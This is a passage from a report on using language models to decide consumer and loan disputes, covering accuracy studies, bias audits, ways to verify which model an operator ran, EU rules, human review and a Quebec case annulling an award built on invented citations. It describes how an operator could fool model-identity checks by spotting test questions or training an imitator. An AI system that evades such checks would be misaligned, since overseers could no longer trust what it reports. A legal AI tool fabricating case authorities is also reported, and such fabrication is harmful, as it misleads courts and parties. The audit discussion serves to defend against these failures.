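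In the domain-name cases, the best accuracy was 73%, against 67% for always backing the complainant. All three models favoured complainants. Mistral backed them in all but two of the 351 cases, and even the most balanced set-up ruled for the domain's owner in only 31% of the cases that owners had won. Pawar and colleagues had excluded the cases in which the owner filed no defence, which were most of the 3,681 they collected. If they had included those cases, always backing the complainant would have been far more accurate.

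These results may overstate how well the models judge, because the system worked from summaries of the commission's published decisions. It saw the facts and arguments, though not the ruling, as the commission chose to recount them after deciding. In one case, an insurer said thieves had taken the vehicle on 18 December 2002, the day before the policy began, and the owner said they took it on 23 December. GPT-4o-mini sided with the owner, as the commission had. But the system could read in the summary that a court had accepted the police report confirming the theft, so others had already made the difficult decision about whom to believe.

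None of these experiments directly tested how well models settle disputed facts. Posner and Saran's model received a statement of agreed facts, and Suttle and Lillis gave every judge the same account of events. A model that applies precedent well may still be unable to tell which of two market traders took 60 dollars from the cash box. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 review of some 200 studies found that people could tell lies from truth only about 54% of the time. A model could still help without detecting lies, by comparing statements with receipts and messages and asking each side about the gaps.

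### How often people get it wrong

The judges in the war-crimes experiment often disagreed with one another. When precedent supported conviction and the defendant was remorseful, 40% upheld the conviction and 60% overturned it, so two judges picked at random would have disagreed about half the time. Three of the 31 judges, who had only an hour, wrote reasons that contradicted their own decisions. GPT-4o never did this.

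Arbitrators are harder to study than judges because most awards are private. In tests published in 2016, Rebecca Helm, Andrew Wistrich and Jeffrey Rachlinski found that experienced arbitrators made much the same reasoning errors as judges. Bail decisions are among the few that can be checked later, because the defendant either returns to court or doesn't. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) estimated that an algorithm using the same information as New York's judges could cut jailing by 41.9% without any increase in crime. But the algorithm predicted one measurable outcome, and few disputes over goods or debts have an outcome so easy to check.

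Delay is also an error if it makes the remedy worthless. Suppose a court gets 90% of cases right but takes ten years, while an AI forum gets 75% right in a week. To someone who can earn 10% a year on money, 1,000 dollars in ten years is worth 386 dollars now. On a 1,000-dollar claim, a claimant with a good case can therefore expect 347 dollars from the court and 750 from the forum. Someone who owes nothing can expect to lose 39 dollars in the court and 250 in the forum. Compared with the court, the forum does more good than harm if more than about a third of the claims are justified.

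Bribery, unlike ordinary error, nearly always favours the same people. If a judge sells one ruling in five to the richer side and gets 95% of the rest right, a poor party with a good case wins 76% of the time and a rich one wins 96%. A model that was right 80% of the time for both would be better for the poor party. But if the richer side's better submissions cut the poor party's chances to 70%, the poor party would do better with the corrupt judge. So an operator needs to know the model's accuracy for the weaker side.

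### The remedy people actually have

Most studies compare models with federal judges or official examiners. For people who can't reach either, the relevant comparison is with having no forum. If a buyer has no usable forum, the seller keeps the money. This has the same effect as ruling for the seller in every case, which is the wrong result whenever the buyer's claim is justified.

Let q be the share of claims that are justified and a the forum's accuracy. Let w be how much worse it is to make an innocent person pay than to leave a cheated one without a refund. Out of all claims, the forum puts right a share qa and wrongly charges a share (1 − q)(1 − a). It is better than nothing if

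qa > w(1 − q)(1 − a)

| Share of claims that are justified | Accuracy needed if both errors are equally bad | Accuracy needed if charging the innocent is twice as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 57% |
| 40% | 60% | 75% |
| 20% | 80% | 89% |

A model that failed the Polish exam might therefore still be worth using for complaints about missing parcels, if most of the complaints are honest. But low fees attract false claims, and if the honest share falls from 60% to 20%, a forum with 75% accuracy goes from being clearly useful to doing more harm than good. An operator would need to measure both the model's accuracy and the share of false claims, before and after launch.

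Whether a fairly accurate forum is an improvement also depends on who lacked a remedy before. It helps a village shopper cheated out of 40 dollars, who had none. An Indian bank can already use the courts, since it has lawyers and can wait. In loan disputes, the forum should therefore be compared with a court hearing that the borrower attends, and it should have to show that borrowers with a good defence win at least as often as they would there.

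## How outsiders can check a running system

Suppose a private forum in a city with slow courts uses a language model to decide 10,000 loan disputes a year between banks and borrowers. The operator advertises 95% accuracy in its own tests. A borrower who loses can't tell from that figure whether the forum favours banks, or whether the operator tested the same model that decided the case. The figure also gives the borrower's neighbours little reason to accept the next ruling. Outsiders can investigate all three issues, but each needs different evidence.

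### Running the same case twice

The most direct check for bias is a mirrored-case test. An auditor takes 500 loan files and has the system decide each one twice, once with a bank as the lender and once with a private individual, keeping everything else the same. The auditor uses only files in which the law treats both kinds of lender alike, because otherwise a different ruling might be correct.

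Suppose the two rulings match in 458 pairs. In 30 pairs the lender wins only as a bank, and in 12 it wins only as an individual. The matching pairs say nothing about which way the system leans. If the lender's identity had no effect, the other 42 would come from the model's ordinary randomness and would split about evenly. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, measures how far the split is from even. If b and c are the two counts, the statistic is

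(b − c)² / (b + c)

The test statistic here is 18²/42, or 7.7. If identity made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur in only 5% of tests, and one of 7.7 or more in about one test in 180, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Being a bank wins the lender a net 18 cases in 500, or 3.6%, which comes to about 360 of the forum's 10,000 cases a year.

An unstable model makes bias harder to see because it produces many mismatched pairs in both directions. GPT-4o changed its answer in 24 of 100 repeated runs of the war-crimes appeal. An auditor can therefore run each version several times and compare how often the lender wins in each.

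The test also misses any bias that doesn't depend on the lender's identity. An operator's instruction to work out the outstanding balance helps every lender, so the two rulings would match. A model swayed by polished writing would also pass, although banks file more polished documents than borrowers do. To detect the first bias, the auditor needs cases with a clear right answer under the rules the parties agreed to, such as one where the borrower has a receipt for full repayment, and then has to count the errors against each side. To detect the second, the auditor can swap the two sides' writing styles and keep the facts the same.

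Testing many characteristics causes false alarms. An auditor who checks 20 of them at the 5% threshold should expect one alarm even from an unbiased system. Choosing the characteristics in advance and retesting any alarm on fresh files removes most of these false alarms.

Running the test on a live forum is harder. Filing 1,000 disputes would cost 2.5 million dollars at the American Arbitration Association's fee of 2,500 dollars, but only 5,000 dollars at a forum that charged 5 dollars. The auditor would also need the operator's permission to file invented disputes, and an operator who knows about the test could treat those files with special care. The auditor will usually test a copy of the system instead, and then has to establish that the copy matches the one that decides real cases.

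### How many cases are enough

Arbitrus produced no fabrications in its makers' 100 test cases, but that result does not rule out an error rate of 3%. As a rule of thumb, if there are no errors in n test cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

| Test cases with no error | Highest error rate that remains plausible | Errors that rate would cause in 10,000 disputes |
|---|---|---|
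| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

These limits hold only if the test cases resemble the real ones. Testing a system on three thousand tidy files reveals little about how it handles blurred photographs and missing pages.

Finding bias takes more cases than people tend to expect. If the bank's advantage were as large as in the example, a test of 500 files would detect it about four times in five. Detecting an advantage half that size equally often would take about 2,000 files. With only 83 files, the advantage in the example would produce about five mismatched pairs in the bank's favour and two against it. The statistic would be 1.3, and the operator could truthfully report finding no significant bias. A published audit should therefore state the smallest bias it could have detected.

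### What published outcomes can show

A human arbitrator asked to decide the same case twice would remember the first decision, so researchers have had to look for bias in records of past awards. California makes this possible by requiring arbitration bodies to publish certain details of consumer cases, including employment cases under terms the employer wrote. The details include the employer, the arbitrator, the dates, the sums claimed and awarded, and the fees.

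In *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration*, the labour relations scholar Alexander Colvin used these records to examine 1,213 awards that the American Arbitration Association administered between 2003 and 2007. Employees won 21.4% of them. Earlier studies had found that employees won 36% of federal discrimination trials and 57% of state-court employment trials that did not involve civil rights claims.

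That gap doesn't prove that arbitrators favoured employers, because the cases may have differed. Colvin suggests that arbitration may attract more low-value claims, and the two systems also settle different shares of their cases. Settlement alone can produce a large gap. Suppose companies new to arbitration and companies with long experience of it each face 100 claims, half of them justified. The newcomers settle nothing, while the experienced companies settle 40 of their 50 justified claims. An arbitrator who never makes a mistake will then rule for employees in 50% of the newcomers' cases and 17% of the experienced companies' remaining cases. The raw win rates would look like strong evidence of favouritism towards repeat players.

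Comparisons within one forum are more informative. Colvin found that employees won less often, and won less money, against employers with several cases. Large employers have better lawyers and more practice, which could explain this without bias. But employees also did worse when the same arbitrator had handled more than one case for the same employer, which is harder to explain by the employer's resources. Colvin and Gough (2015) found both patterns again in 2,802 awards over eleven years. Andrea Chandrasekher and David Horton write, in an abstract posted by the consumer group Public Citizen, that earlier studies had not determined whether repeat players win because of their experience in the forum or because of the kind of companies they are.

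The best evidence comes from American disputes between investors and brokers, where the industry's regulator, FINRA, draws a random list of possible arbitrators and each side strikes out some of the names. The accountancy firm Ernst & Young has verified the draw. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied about 5,000 of these disputes and found that some arbitrators consistently award less than others. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the sum claimed, or $33,600 on a typical claim of $240,000. Industry-friendly arbitrators were also 50% more likely to get the case than consumer-friendly ones, whereas two equally informed sides would have struck out the extremes at each end. Because the lists were random, the nature of the case can't easily explain this difference. Unlike brokers, consumers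 mostly don't know which arbitrators to avoid, though hiring a specialist lawyer narrows the gap.

Egan and colleagues also modeled how arbitrators respond. Arbitrators who are paid only when chosen have a reason to lean towards the better-informed side, so the whole pool shifts towards that side. In the model, choosing arbitrators without either side's input would raise the average award by 60,000 dollars, and 40% of that increase comes from undoing the shift in the pool. Doubling arbitrators' pay would leave consumers worse off because it raises the reward for being chosen.

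Indian loan platforms that draw arbitrators at random could run a similar test. Suppose two arbitrators each decide 400 cases that borrowers defended, and the first rules for the bank in 85% of them and the second in 75%. If the platform assigned the cases at random, a gap that wide would arise by chance less than one time in 2,000. If the first arbitrator also received more of the bank's cases the next year, that would suggest the bank rewards favourable rulings. The platform would have to publish whether each borrower took part, because a bank should win most undefended cases.

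Comparing arbitrators with one another can't detect a bias they all share. In an AI forum, a single model may decide every case, leaving no other arbitrator to compare it with. But an auditor can rerun the model, which is impossible with a human arbitrator. Where a person signs a model's draft, comparing arbitrators and rerunning the model are both useful. The forum could publish what California requires, plus the model version and whether the signed award differed from the draft.

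### Proving which system ran

An audit is of little use if the operator later changes the system. An operator might switch to a cheaper model or add a sentence to the instructions at a bank's request. Commercial model services raise the same concern because the customer sees only the answers.

The cheapest safeguard is a log that records each file, the model version, the instructions, the settings, the draft and any changes by a human reviewer. Operators can make tampering visible with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing one comma in the file changes the hash completely. If each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and the parties receive the latest hash with their ruling, nobody can secretly rewrite an old entry.

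The operator can also publish fingerprints of the model and the instructions before it takes any cases. It can keep the instructions private until a court or auditor needs to see them, and anyone can then check that the text matches the fingerprint. An operator that rents its model usually can't fingerprint the model, because only the developer has the files. But it can name a fixed version and promise not to change it during a case. The American Arbitration Association's rules don't include this promise.

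A published fingerprint proves that a file hasn't changed, but not that the operator used it. An auditor can test which model is running by questioning the system from outside. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares a service's one-word answers with those of a copy that the auditor trusts. Each model has its own pattern of answers, and an audit needs at most a few hundred tokens of output. But an operator might recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model, or train a cheap model to imitate the pattern. If a forum accepts only case files, the auditor would need special access to ask such questions. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) concludes that methods relying on outputs alone are often not very robust, while others need access to the system's internals or an honest provider.

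Secure hardware gives stronger evidence. Some chips have a sealed area that the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip calculates the fingerprint of the program it has loaded and puts it in a certificate, which it signs with a key that the manufacturer built in. A borrower's lawyer could check that the fingerprint in the certificate matches the published one. The sealed area can also hide the borrower's bank statements from the operator. The parties have to trust the chip's maker and hope that nobody has found a way to break into the sealed area.

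A cryptographic proof shows mathematically that a given answer came from running a particular model on a particular input, and anyone can check it without seeing the model or trusting a chip. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a system that would catch an operator who used a cheaper model, a less precise copy of the right one, or a reply prepared in advance.

Methods of checking a system differ greatly in how much time they add. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) cites tests in which secure hardware took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as ordinary hardware on older image-recognition models. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that the secure mode of a leading Nvidia chip slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%. Full proofs take under a second for small models that work on tables of figures, but those models need only microseconds to produce an answer. For a language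 model with 13 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models, Haochen Sun and colleagues needed up to 15 minutes per proof in 2024.

| Method | What an outsider can establish | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log with linked fingerprints | Nobody altered the record afterwards | Almost nothing |
| Published fingerprints | The model or instructions haven't changed | Almost nothing |
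| Questions from outside | The answers resemble those of a trusted copy | A few hundred tokens per audit |
| Secure hardware | A particular program ran, if the chip is sound | Under 7% more time for typical language-model queries |
| Proof for every ruling | A particular model gave this answer | Up to 15 minutes for a mid-sized model in 2024 |

Operators can avoid most of the cost by proving only a sample of their rulings. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach and reports that it reduces a service's capacity by less than 1%. Suppose an operator secretly uses a cheaper model in one case out of ten, and an auditor demands proofs for one case in a hundred, chosen at random after the rulings are out. Over 10,000 cases the auditor would expect to catch ten of the swaps, and the chance of missing them all is about one in 22,000. Sampling works well against an operator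 who cheats routinely to save money, but if an operator swaps the model in a single large case as a favour to a bank, the swap would go unnoticed 99 times out of 100. Large claims should therefore always come with a proof or a hardware certificate.

The same tools could help with AI juries on blockchains, where users can't tell from a vote which model produced it. GenLayer could require a hardware certificate from each validator, so users could check whether five jurors were five copies of one model.

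None of these methods shows that a ruling is fair. If the operator's instructions tell the model to favour the lender in doubtful cases, a fingerprint, a secure chip and a cryptographic proof will all confirm that the model received exactly those instructions. The methods also don't show that the evidence is true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that such tools can guarantee that data came from a particular website but not that the website is right. A courier's site may list a parcel as delivered when it went to the wrong door. The proofs do connect an audit to a case. If an auditor has tested the system with a certain fingerprint and found little bias, a borrower whose ruling carries the same fingerprint knows that the result applies to the system that decided the dispute.

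### Do people accept rulings from AI?

Most experiments have found that people prefer a human judge. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of the research, describes a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng in which people saw AI judges as riskier and less acceptable than human ones. Approval was higher among racial and ethnic minorities. The review also cites a 2018 Pew survey in which 56% of Americans found it unacceptable to use software to assess the risk posed by people up for parole, and 42% found it acceptable.

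People are less hostile to AI in smaller matters. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), participants gave the fairness of AI recommendations an average score of 2.92 on a scale from 1 to 5. They averaged 3.28 when asked whether the benefits of using AI in legal mediation outweigh the risks. Both figures are close to the middle of the scale, and the second suggests that some people would use a system whose fairness they doubt.

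Procedure also affects whether people accept a decision. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022) that people rated human judges as fairer than AI ones, but that the gap narrowed when the AI process included a hearing and gave understandable reasons. A forum could offer both cheaply, for example by letting a borrower explain missed payments in a voice message.

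These results come mostly from rich countries with working courts. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), an earlier review, lists American studies of 545 people on hiring, 502 on a risk score for criminal defendants, and 71 on dividing goods. Experiments that ask people in countries with distrusted courts to accept an AI's ruling on a real dispute are very hard to find. The nearest evidence concerns corruption in general. Noah Castelo's *Perceived corruption reduces algorithm aversion* (2024) reports that people mind algorithms less when they think the human decision-makers are corrupt. American minorities' greater approval may have a similar cause, if they expect worse treatment from human judges. A better study would offer people in a place like Bihar a choice between an AI ruling next week and a court hearing years from now, using the delays and costs they actually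 face.

Even a good study of this kind would measure only perceived legitimacy, meaning whether people believe that a forum is entitled to decide. Deserved legitimacy depends on how the forum behaves, including how often it is right and whether its mistakes fall evenly on both sides. People might avoid an accurate forum because a machine runs it, and lose money they could have recovered, or they might trust a bad forum because its decisions are well written. The model that failed Poland's exam for procurement judges produced a judgment that looked professional at first sight.

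Explanations make the second danger worse. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) tested how different kinds of explanation affect people's sense of justice, but deliberately set aside whether the explanations reflected how the system worked. The paper acknowledges that this accuracy matters if explanations are to be more than comforting stories. A stronger experiment would randomly assign borrowers to an accurate or an inaccurate forum, with equally polite explanations in both. If borrowers rated the two forums the same, their trust would not be evidence of quality.

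Winners tend to rate a forum as fairer than losers do, so satisfaction surveys partly measure who won. Suppose 80% of winners and 40% of losers call a forum fair, and banks win 95% of their cases against borrowers. Then 78% of banks and 42% of borrowers would call it fair, whether or not the rulings were correct. Operators that publish satisfaction scores should report winners and losers separately, and say how many of each answered.

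### The European Union's rules

The EU has the most detailed law on AI in dispute resolution. Its AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, which makes them legal but subject to strict duties. These uses include helping judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and doing similar work in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. An explanatory recital limits the second group to procedures whose outcome has legal effects for the parties.

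The duties for these systems don't apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, except that those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore launch an AI arbitrator in November 2027 and have a reason to avoid improving it. Authorities began enforcing other parts of the Act, along with new transparency rules, on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Among other things, the transparency rules require chatbots to make clear to users that they are talking to a machine.

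The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain which dispute tools count as high-risk. A human signature does not change a tool's classification, and a procedure that binds only the trader is enough to bring the tool within the rules.

| Use of AI | Position under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Drafting a binding award | High-risk |
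| Choosing precedents to fit the facts of a case | High-risk |
| Sorting new claims by type | Normally exempt as a narrow or preparatory task |
| Transcribing hearings or assigning cases | Not high-risk |
| Helping with a recommendation that neither side must accept | Not high-risk |

By this reading, an AI system that drafted rulings for the EU's platform dispute bodies would not be high-risk, because platforms may ignore those rulings. A chatbot that advises two market traders would not be high-risk either. An AI jury that releases money from escrow is harder to classify, because national law determines whether its verdict has legal effects.

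The EU's AI Act will require companies that make high-risk systems to manage risks, test each system, keep technical documentation and records, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. These duties cover much of what an auditor would want to see. However, the Act lets providers of dispute-resolution systems do the conformity assessment themselves, without an outside body. The technical standards that would define good testing are also late. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on how providers manage quality.

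Some questions about who must comply remain open. Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026), a post by an arbitration specialist, argues that arbitrators who use such tools are "deployers" with their own duties. It criticises the draft guidelines for treating arbitration institutions as if they decide disputes, when they normally only administer them. That objection is weaker where the institution supplies the software that drafts the award, as the American Arbitration Association does. The guidelines also leave unclear whether the Act covers an arbitration held outside the EU if the winner might enforce the award against property inside it.

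EU rules on consumer disputes, amended in 2025, require dispute bodies to tell people when automated means help decide a case and give them a right to ask for human review. The rules cover fixed-rule software as well as AI.

### Who would audit where the state is weak

Europe's rules assume that authorities can demand documents and impose fines. In a country with weak courts, the regulator may be weak as well, or the operator may have friends in it. But some regulators are much stronger than the courts around them. India's central bank, for example, can give orders to every bank it supervises, so it could require them to use only forums that publish their outcomes and accept mirrored-case tests.

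Private auditors could do the technical work, but an operator that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one who finds bias, which recreates the repeat-player problem. A study published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants polluted less. An association of forums could copy all three measures. But the plants in Gujarat also had a state regulator to fear, so the result doesn't show that honest reports are enough on their own.

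Without such a regulator, the pressure would have to come from organisations the operator depends on. A mobile-money company that carries out a forum's rulings could refuse to move money for any forum without a recent audit. A trade association could send its members' disputes only to audited forums. Foreign donors who pay for a pilot could insist that the results be published, good or bad. Each has its own interests, so a mobile-money company that earns more from banks than from borrowers may not look hard for bias in the banks' favour.

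Universities, journalists and legal-aid groups are more independent but usually lack access. They could still learn a lot if every ruling came with the file, the reasons and the system's fingerprint in a form the parties could share. If the operator let it use the system, a legal-aid group could collect 500 files from willing borrowers and rerun them with the lender's identity changed. Otherwise, it could still compare outcomes between banks and small lenders, though this comparison would have the same problems as raw win rates.

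Audit costs matter most for small forums. If a competent yearly audit costs 20,000 dollars, it adds 2 dollars to each ruling at a forum that hears 10,000 cases a year and 100 dollars at one that hears 200. A village forum could not charge that much, so small forums would have to share a system and split the cost of one audit. Fifty forums using the same model and instructions would pay 400 dollars each, although the auditor would still have to check any local rules each forum had added.

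## What happens when a party contests the ruling

An AI forum can pass every audit and still decide an individual case wrongly. Suppose it orders a borrower to repay 1,000 dollars, but the borrower has a receipt showing that the debt was repaid months ago. The borrower can request another review by the model, ask for a human reviewer, go to court, or refuse to pay.

### Asking the model again

Running the case again costs almost nothing and takes seconds. It is a good remedy if the model missed something, such as a receipt on page 40 of the upload, or if the borrower has only now found the receipt. It does little to correct a mistake that comes from the operator's instructions or the model's training, because the second run uses the same instructions and the same model. Adding more copies of the same model to an AI jury has the same weakness.

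A second run also favours whoever asks for it. Suppose the model rules for the party in the right 80% of the time and each run is independent. If every loser asks for a second run and the second ruling counts, accuracy stays at 80%, because the second runs reverse as many correct rulings as wrong ones. But if the bank always asks when it loses and borrowers never do, a borrower in the right wins only if the model gets the case right twice, which happens 64% of the time. A bank in the right wins 96% of the time. Real runs tend to repeat one another's mistakes, so the bank's advantage would be smaller, but it would remain.

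An operator can avoid this by running every case twice, including those nobody contests, and sending a case to a person when the two rulings differ. The operator should also start each run in a new conversation, since Suttle and Lillis's trials suggest that some models would reverse a ruling just because the loser objected in the same conversation.

### Asking a person

A human reviewer can phone a borrower, ask a bank about a receipt, and notice when a rule produces an absurd result. Whether reviewers do depends on how much time they have and how much they trust the AI's draft ruling.

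Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested automation bias in 1999 with students flying a simulated aircraft. All the students had fully accurate instruments, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, students using it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

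Experience only partly protects people from following a wrong suggestion. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Some studies, however, find no special deference to machines. In three experiments in the Netherlands, one with civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice.

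How often reviewers depart from software varies widely. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result, and the rights group Panoptykon found that they did so in 0.58% of cases. *Man and machine* (2026), a survey of research on AI and judges, describes a study in which judges followed the recommendation of a risk score 70% of the time, and others in which judges often overrode such scores. All of this software scored or sorted people rather than drafting rulings, and nobody has published comparable figures for arbitrators who sign a model's draft.

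Frequent changes aren't necessarily a good sign. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied American bail judges who overrode an algorithm. About nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm in those cases, and the rest did better. Let e be the share of drafts that are wrong, c the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer corrects, and h the share of right drafts that the reviewer spoils. After review, the share of wrong rulings is

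e(1 − c) + (1 − e)h

The table assumes a reviewer who corrects half of the wrong drafts and spoils one right draft in twenty.

| Wrong drafts | Wrong rulings after review | Share of the reviewer's changes that were improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 71% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 53% |
| 5% | 7.3% | 34% |

A reviewer who improves a mediocre model's draft rulings can make a good model's drafts worse. As models improve, operators should therefore ask reviewers to change a draft only for a reason they can point to in the case file. Published figures on how often reviewers change drafts would not show whether the changes help, so someone would have to recheck a sample of them.

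The best evidence that review can work on debt claims comes from the Los Angeles trial court, which receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments on consumer debts. In a default judgment, the court rules for the lender because the debtor has not responded, and only 6% of debtors there respond. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on each case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for companies that buy old debts. The files averaged 55 pages, which leaves a little over four seconds a page. The audit found that the court should have refused 4% of the judgments outright and reduced the sum in 10%. In 32% of cases, the company should have corrected its papers before the court ruled.

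The researchers then built an assistant that checks each legal requirement and links its recommendation to the supporting passage or table in the file. In a controlled study with 66 law students, the assistant made reviews of the average requirement 6% more accurate and 26% faster. The gains were largest where students had to search through the documents at length. Students caught most, but not all, of the assistant's mistakes. They had more time than court staff, so the study doesn't show how well a reviewer with four minutes would do.

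The links probably matter because checking a quotation is quicker than judging an argument. An operator could also have reviewers decide a random tenth of cases before they see the draft, which would give a running measure of how often they independently agree with the model. This might also slow the growth of automation bias if, as *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) assumes, a judge relies more on a decision aid the more often it appears.

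Even a careful reviewer normally has to apply the operator's rules. If those rules treat any payment without a bank reference as unproven, the reviewer will reject the borrower's handwritten receipt just as the model did. A reviewer employed by the operator also has little reason to question the rules.

### ARIHQ v. Santé Québec

A court is independent of the operator and can cancel a ruling. In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court cancelled an award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* because the arbitrator had relied on AI. This was apparently the first time any court had cancelled an award for this reason.

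Centre de Santé Osman, a private provider of residential care, signed two agreements with a Montreal health authority in August 2019. Its first resident arrived almost three years later. Osman claimed 1,225,000 Canadian dollars for the time in between, when it said its beds were ready. The authority, now part of the public body Santé Québec, refused in August 2021 and confirmed its refusal on 3 November.

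A national agreement between the health ministry and ARIHQ, the association that represents such providers, governed disputes. It gave a provider 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement, and both sides had to agree in writing to extend the deadline. The 90 days, counted from the last refusal, ended on 1 February 2022. ARIHQ sent the notice on 1 August 2024, two and a half years late.

The two sides chose an arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, from the ten names listed in the agreement. He heard them for half a day in July 2025, and on 8 August he dismissed the claim because the notice was late. In early November, a few days before the three-month deadline, Osman and ARIHQ applied to annul the award.

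They first argued that the 90-day clause broke a Quebec rule against changing legal time limits by contract, since the legal limit for such claims is three years. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected the argument because a court reviewing an award may not reconsider whether the arbitrator got the law right. He added that the outcome was at least defensible, since Quebec's Court of Appeal had accepted a similar notice clause in a construction contract.

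The other argument concerned the award's footnotes. Jeanniot had cited an article by a legal scholar, three court decisions and an arbitration award, and none of the five existed. The reference numbers led to unrelated cases. The real decision with the number closest to the invented award's was about a deadline in the labour code, but Jeanniot had cited the invented award for a deadline in a contract. Santé Québec replied that without expert evidence, the court could not conclude that anyone had used AI. Sheehan disagreed because a civil court needs only to find a fact more likely than not, and anybody could look up the references.

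The invented sources were the only authorities behind the arbitrator's own reasoning, so Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and given up checking the result. He said an arbitrator may not do that because the parties choose arbitrators for their skill and integrity, and because writing out the reasons for a decision often reveals that a first impression was wrong. He added that arbitrators must keep their deliberations secret so that the award reflects only their own opinion.

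Sheehan annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, but he refused to ban AI. Arbitrators may use AI, as they may use research assistants and clerks, if they remain responsible for the reasoning. He said an award with a few false references, or one where AI played a minor part, might survive. A court has to weigh how serious the breach was and how far it affected the result.

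Jeanniot gives a different account. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), he told the trade publication Global Arbitration Review that he had written the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities and trusted them without checking. If so, a person made the decision, and the false footnotes are weaker evidence of delegation than the judgment suggests. But Sheehan also reasoned that a proper check of the authorities might have changed the arbitrator's mind, and that holds on either account.

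The case would have ended differently if the tool had cited real decisions, because Osman would have had nothing to find, even if the arbitrator had let the model decide everything. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that practitioners have asked how anyone could tell that a model had decided a case if the award contained no invented sources. The losing party could tell from a log of the drafts and the reviewer's changes, but only if it could see the log.

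Eight and a half months after the award, Osman had gained only the right to start again before a new arbitrator, who could lawfully dismiss the claim because the notice was late.

### What a court may correct

Courts in the country where an arbitration takes place can set the award aside, and courts elsewhere can refuse to enforce it under the New York Convention. The grounds for both are nearly the same because the UNCITRAL Model Law copies most of the Convention's list.

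| Ground | How a machine's ruling might fall under it |
|---|---|
| No valid agreement to arbitrate | The borrower never accepted the clause |
| No proper notice, or no chance to present a case | The notice went to a dead e-mail address, or the system skipped the borrower's files |
| The award goes beyond the dispute | The model also ruled on a second loan |
| The tribunal or procedure differed from what the parties agreed | They chose a person, and software decided |
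| A court has annulled the award, or it is not yet binding | An internal appeal is still open |
| The law doesn't allow arbitration of the subject | Some family disputes, for example |
| Public policy | The award enforces a bribe |

An error alone is not a ground for contesting a ruling. The borrower has no case if the model read the receipt and misjudged it, but can argue that there was no chance to present a defence if the system never opened the file. An outsider cannot tell these two failures apart, so the borrower's rights may depend on whether the operator kept a log.

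Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* points out that Quebec's rule matches the Convention's ground on tribunal and procedure, so courts elsewhere could follow Sheehan, though most require either a serious fault or a link between the fault and the outcome. In Germany, a procedural fault counts only if it presumably affected the award. English law requires "substantial injustice", and a party who could have discovered a fault with reasonable diligence but took part without objecting loses the right to complain. Mayer Brown warns that a party could lose that right by failing to notice the other side's invented citations during the case. This is harsh on a trader without a lawyer, but it can't apply to fakes that first appear in the award.

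American law is at least as narrow. A federal court can annul an award for corruption, bias, serious misconduct or because the arbitrators exceeded their powers. Some courts add "manifest disregard", which means the arbitrator knew the law and deliberately ignored it. In January 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to settle whether that ground exists, according to Bracewell (2026), an American law firm. Even if it does, it would be hard to apply to a model's misunderstanding of the law, because it requires deliberate disobedience.

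### LaPaglia v. Valve

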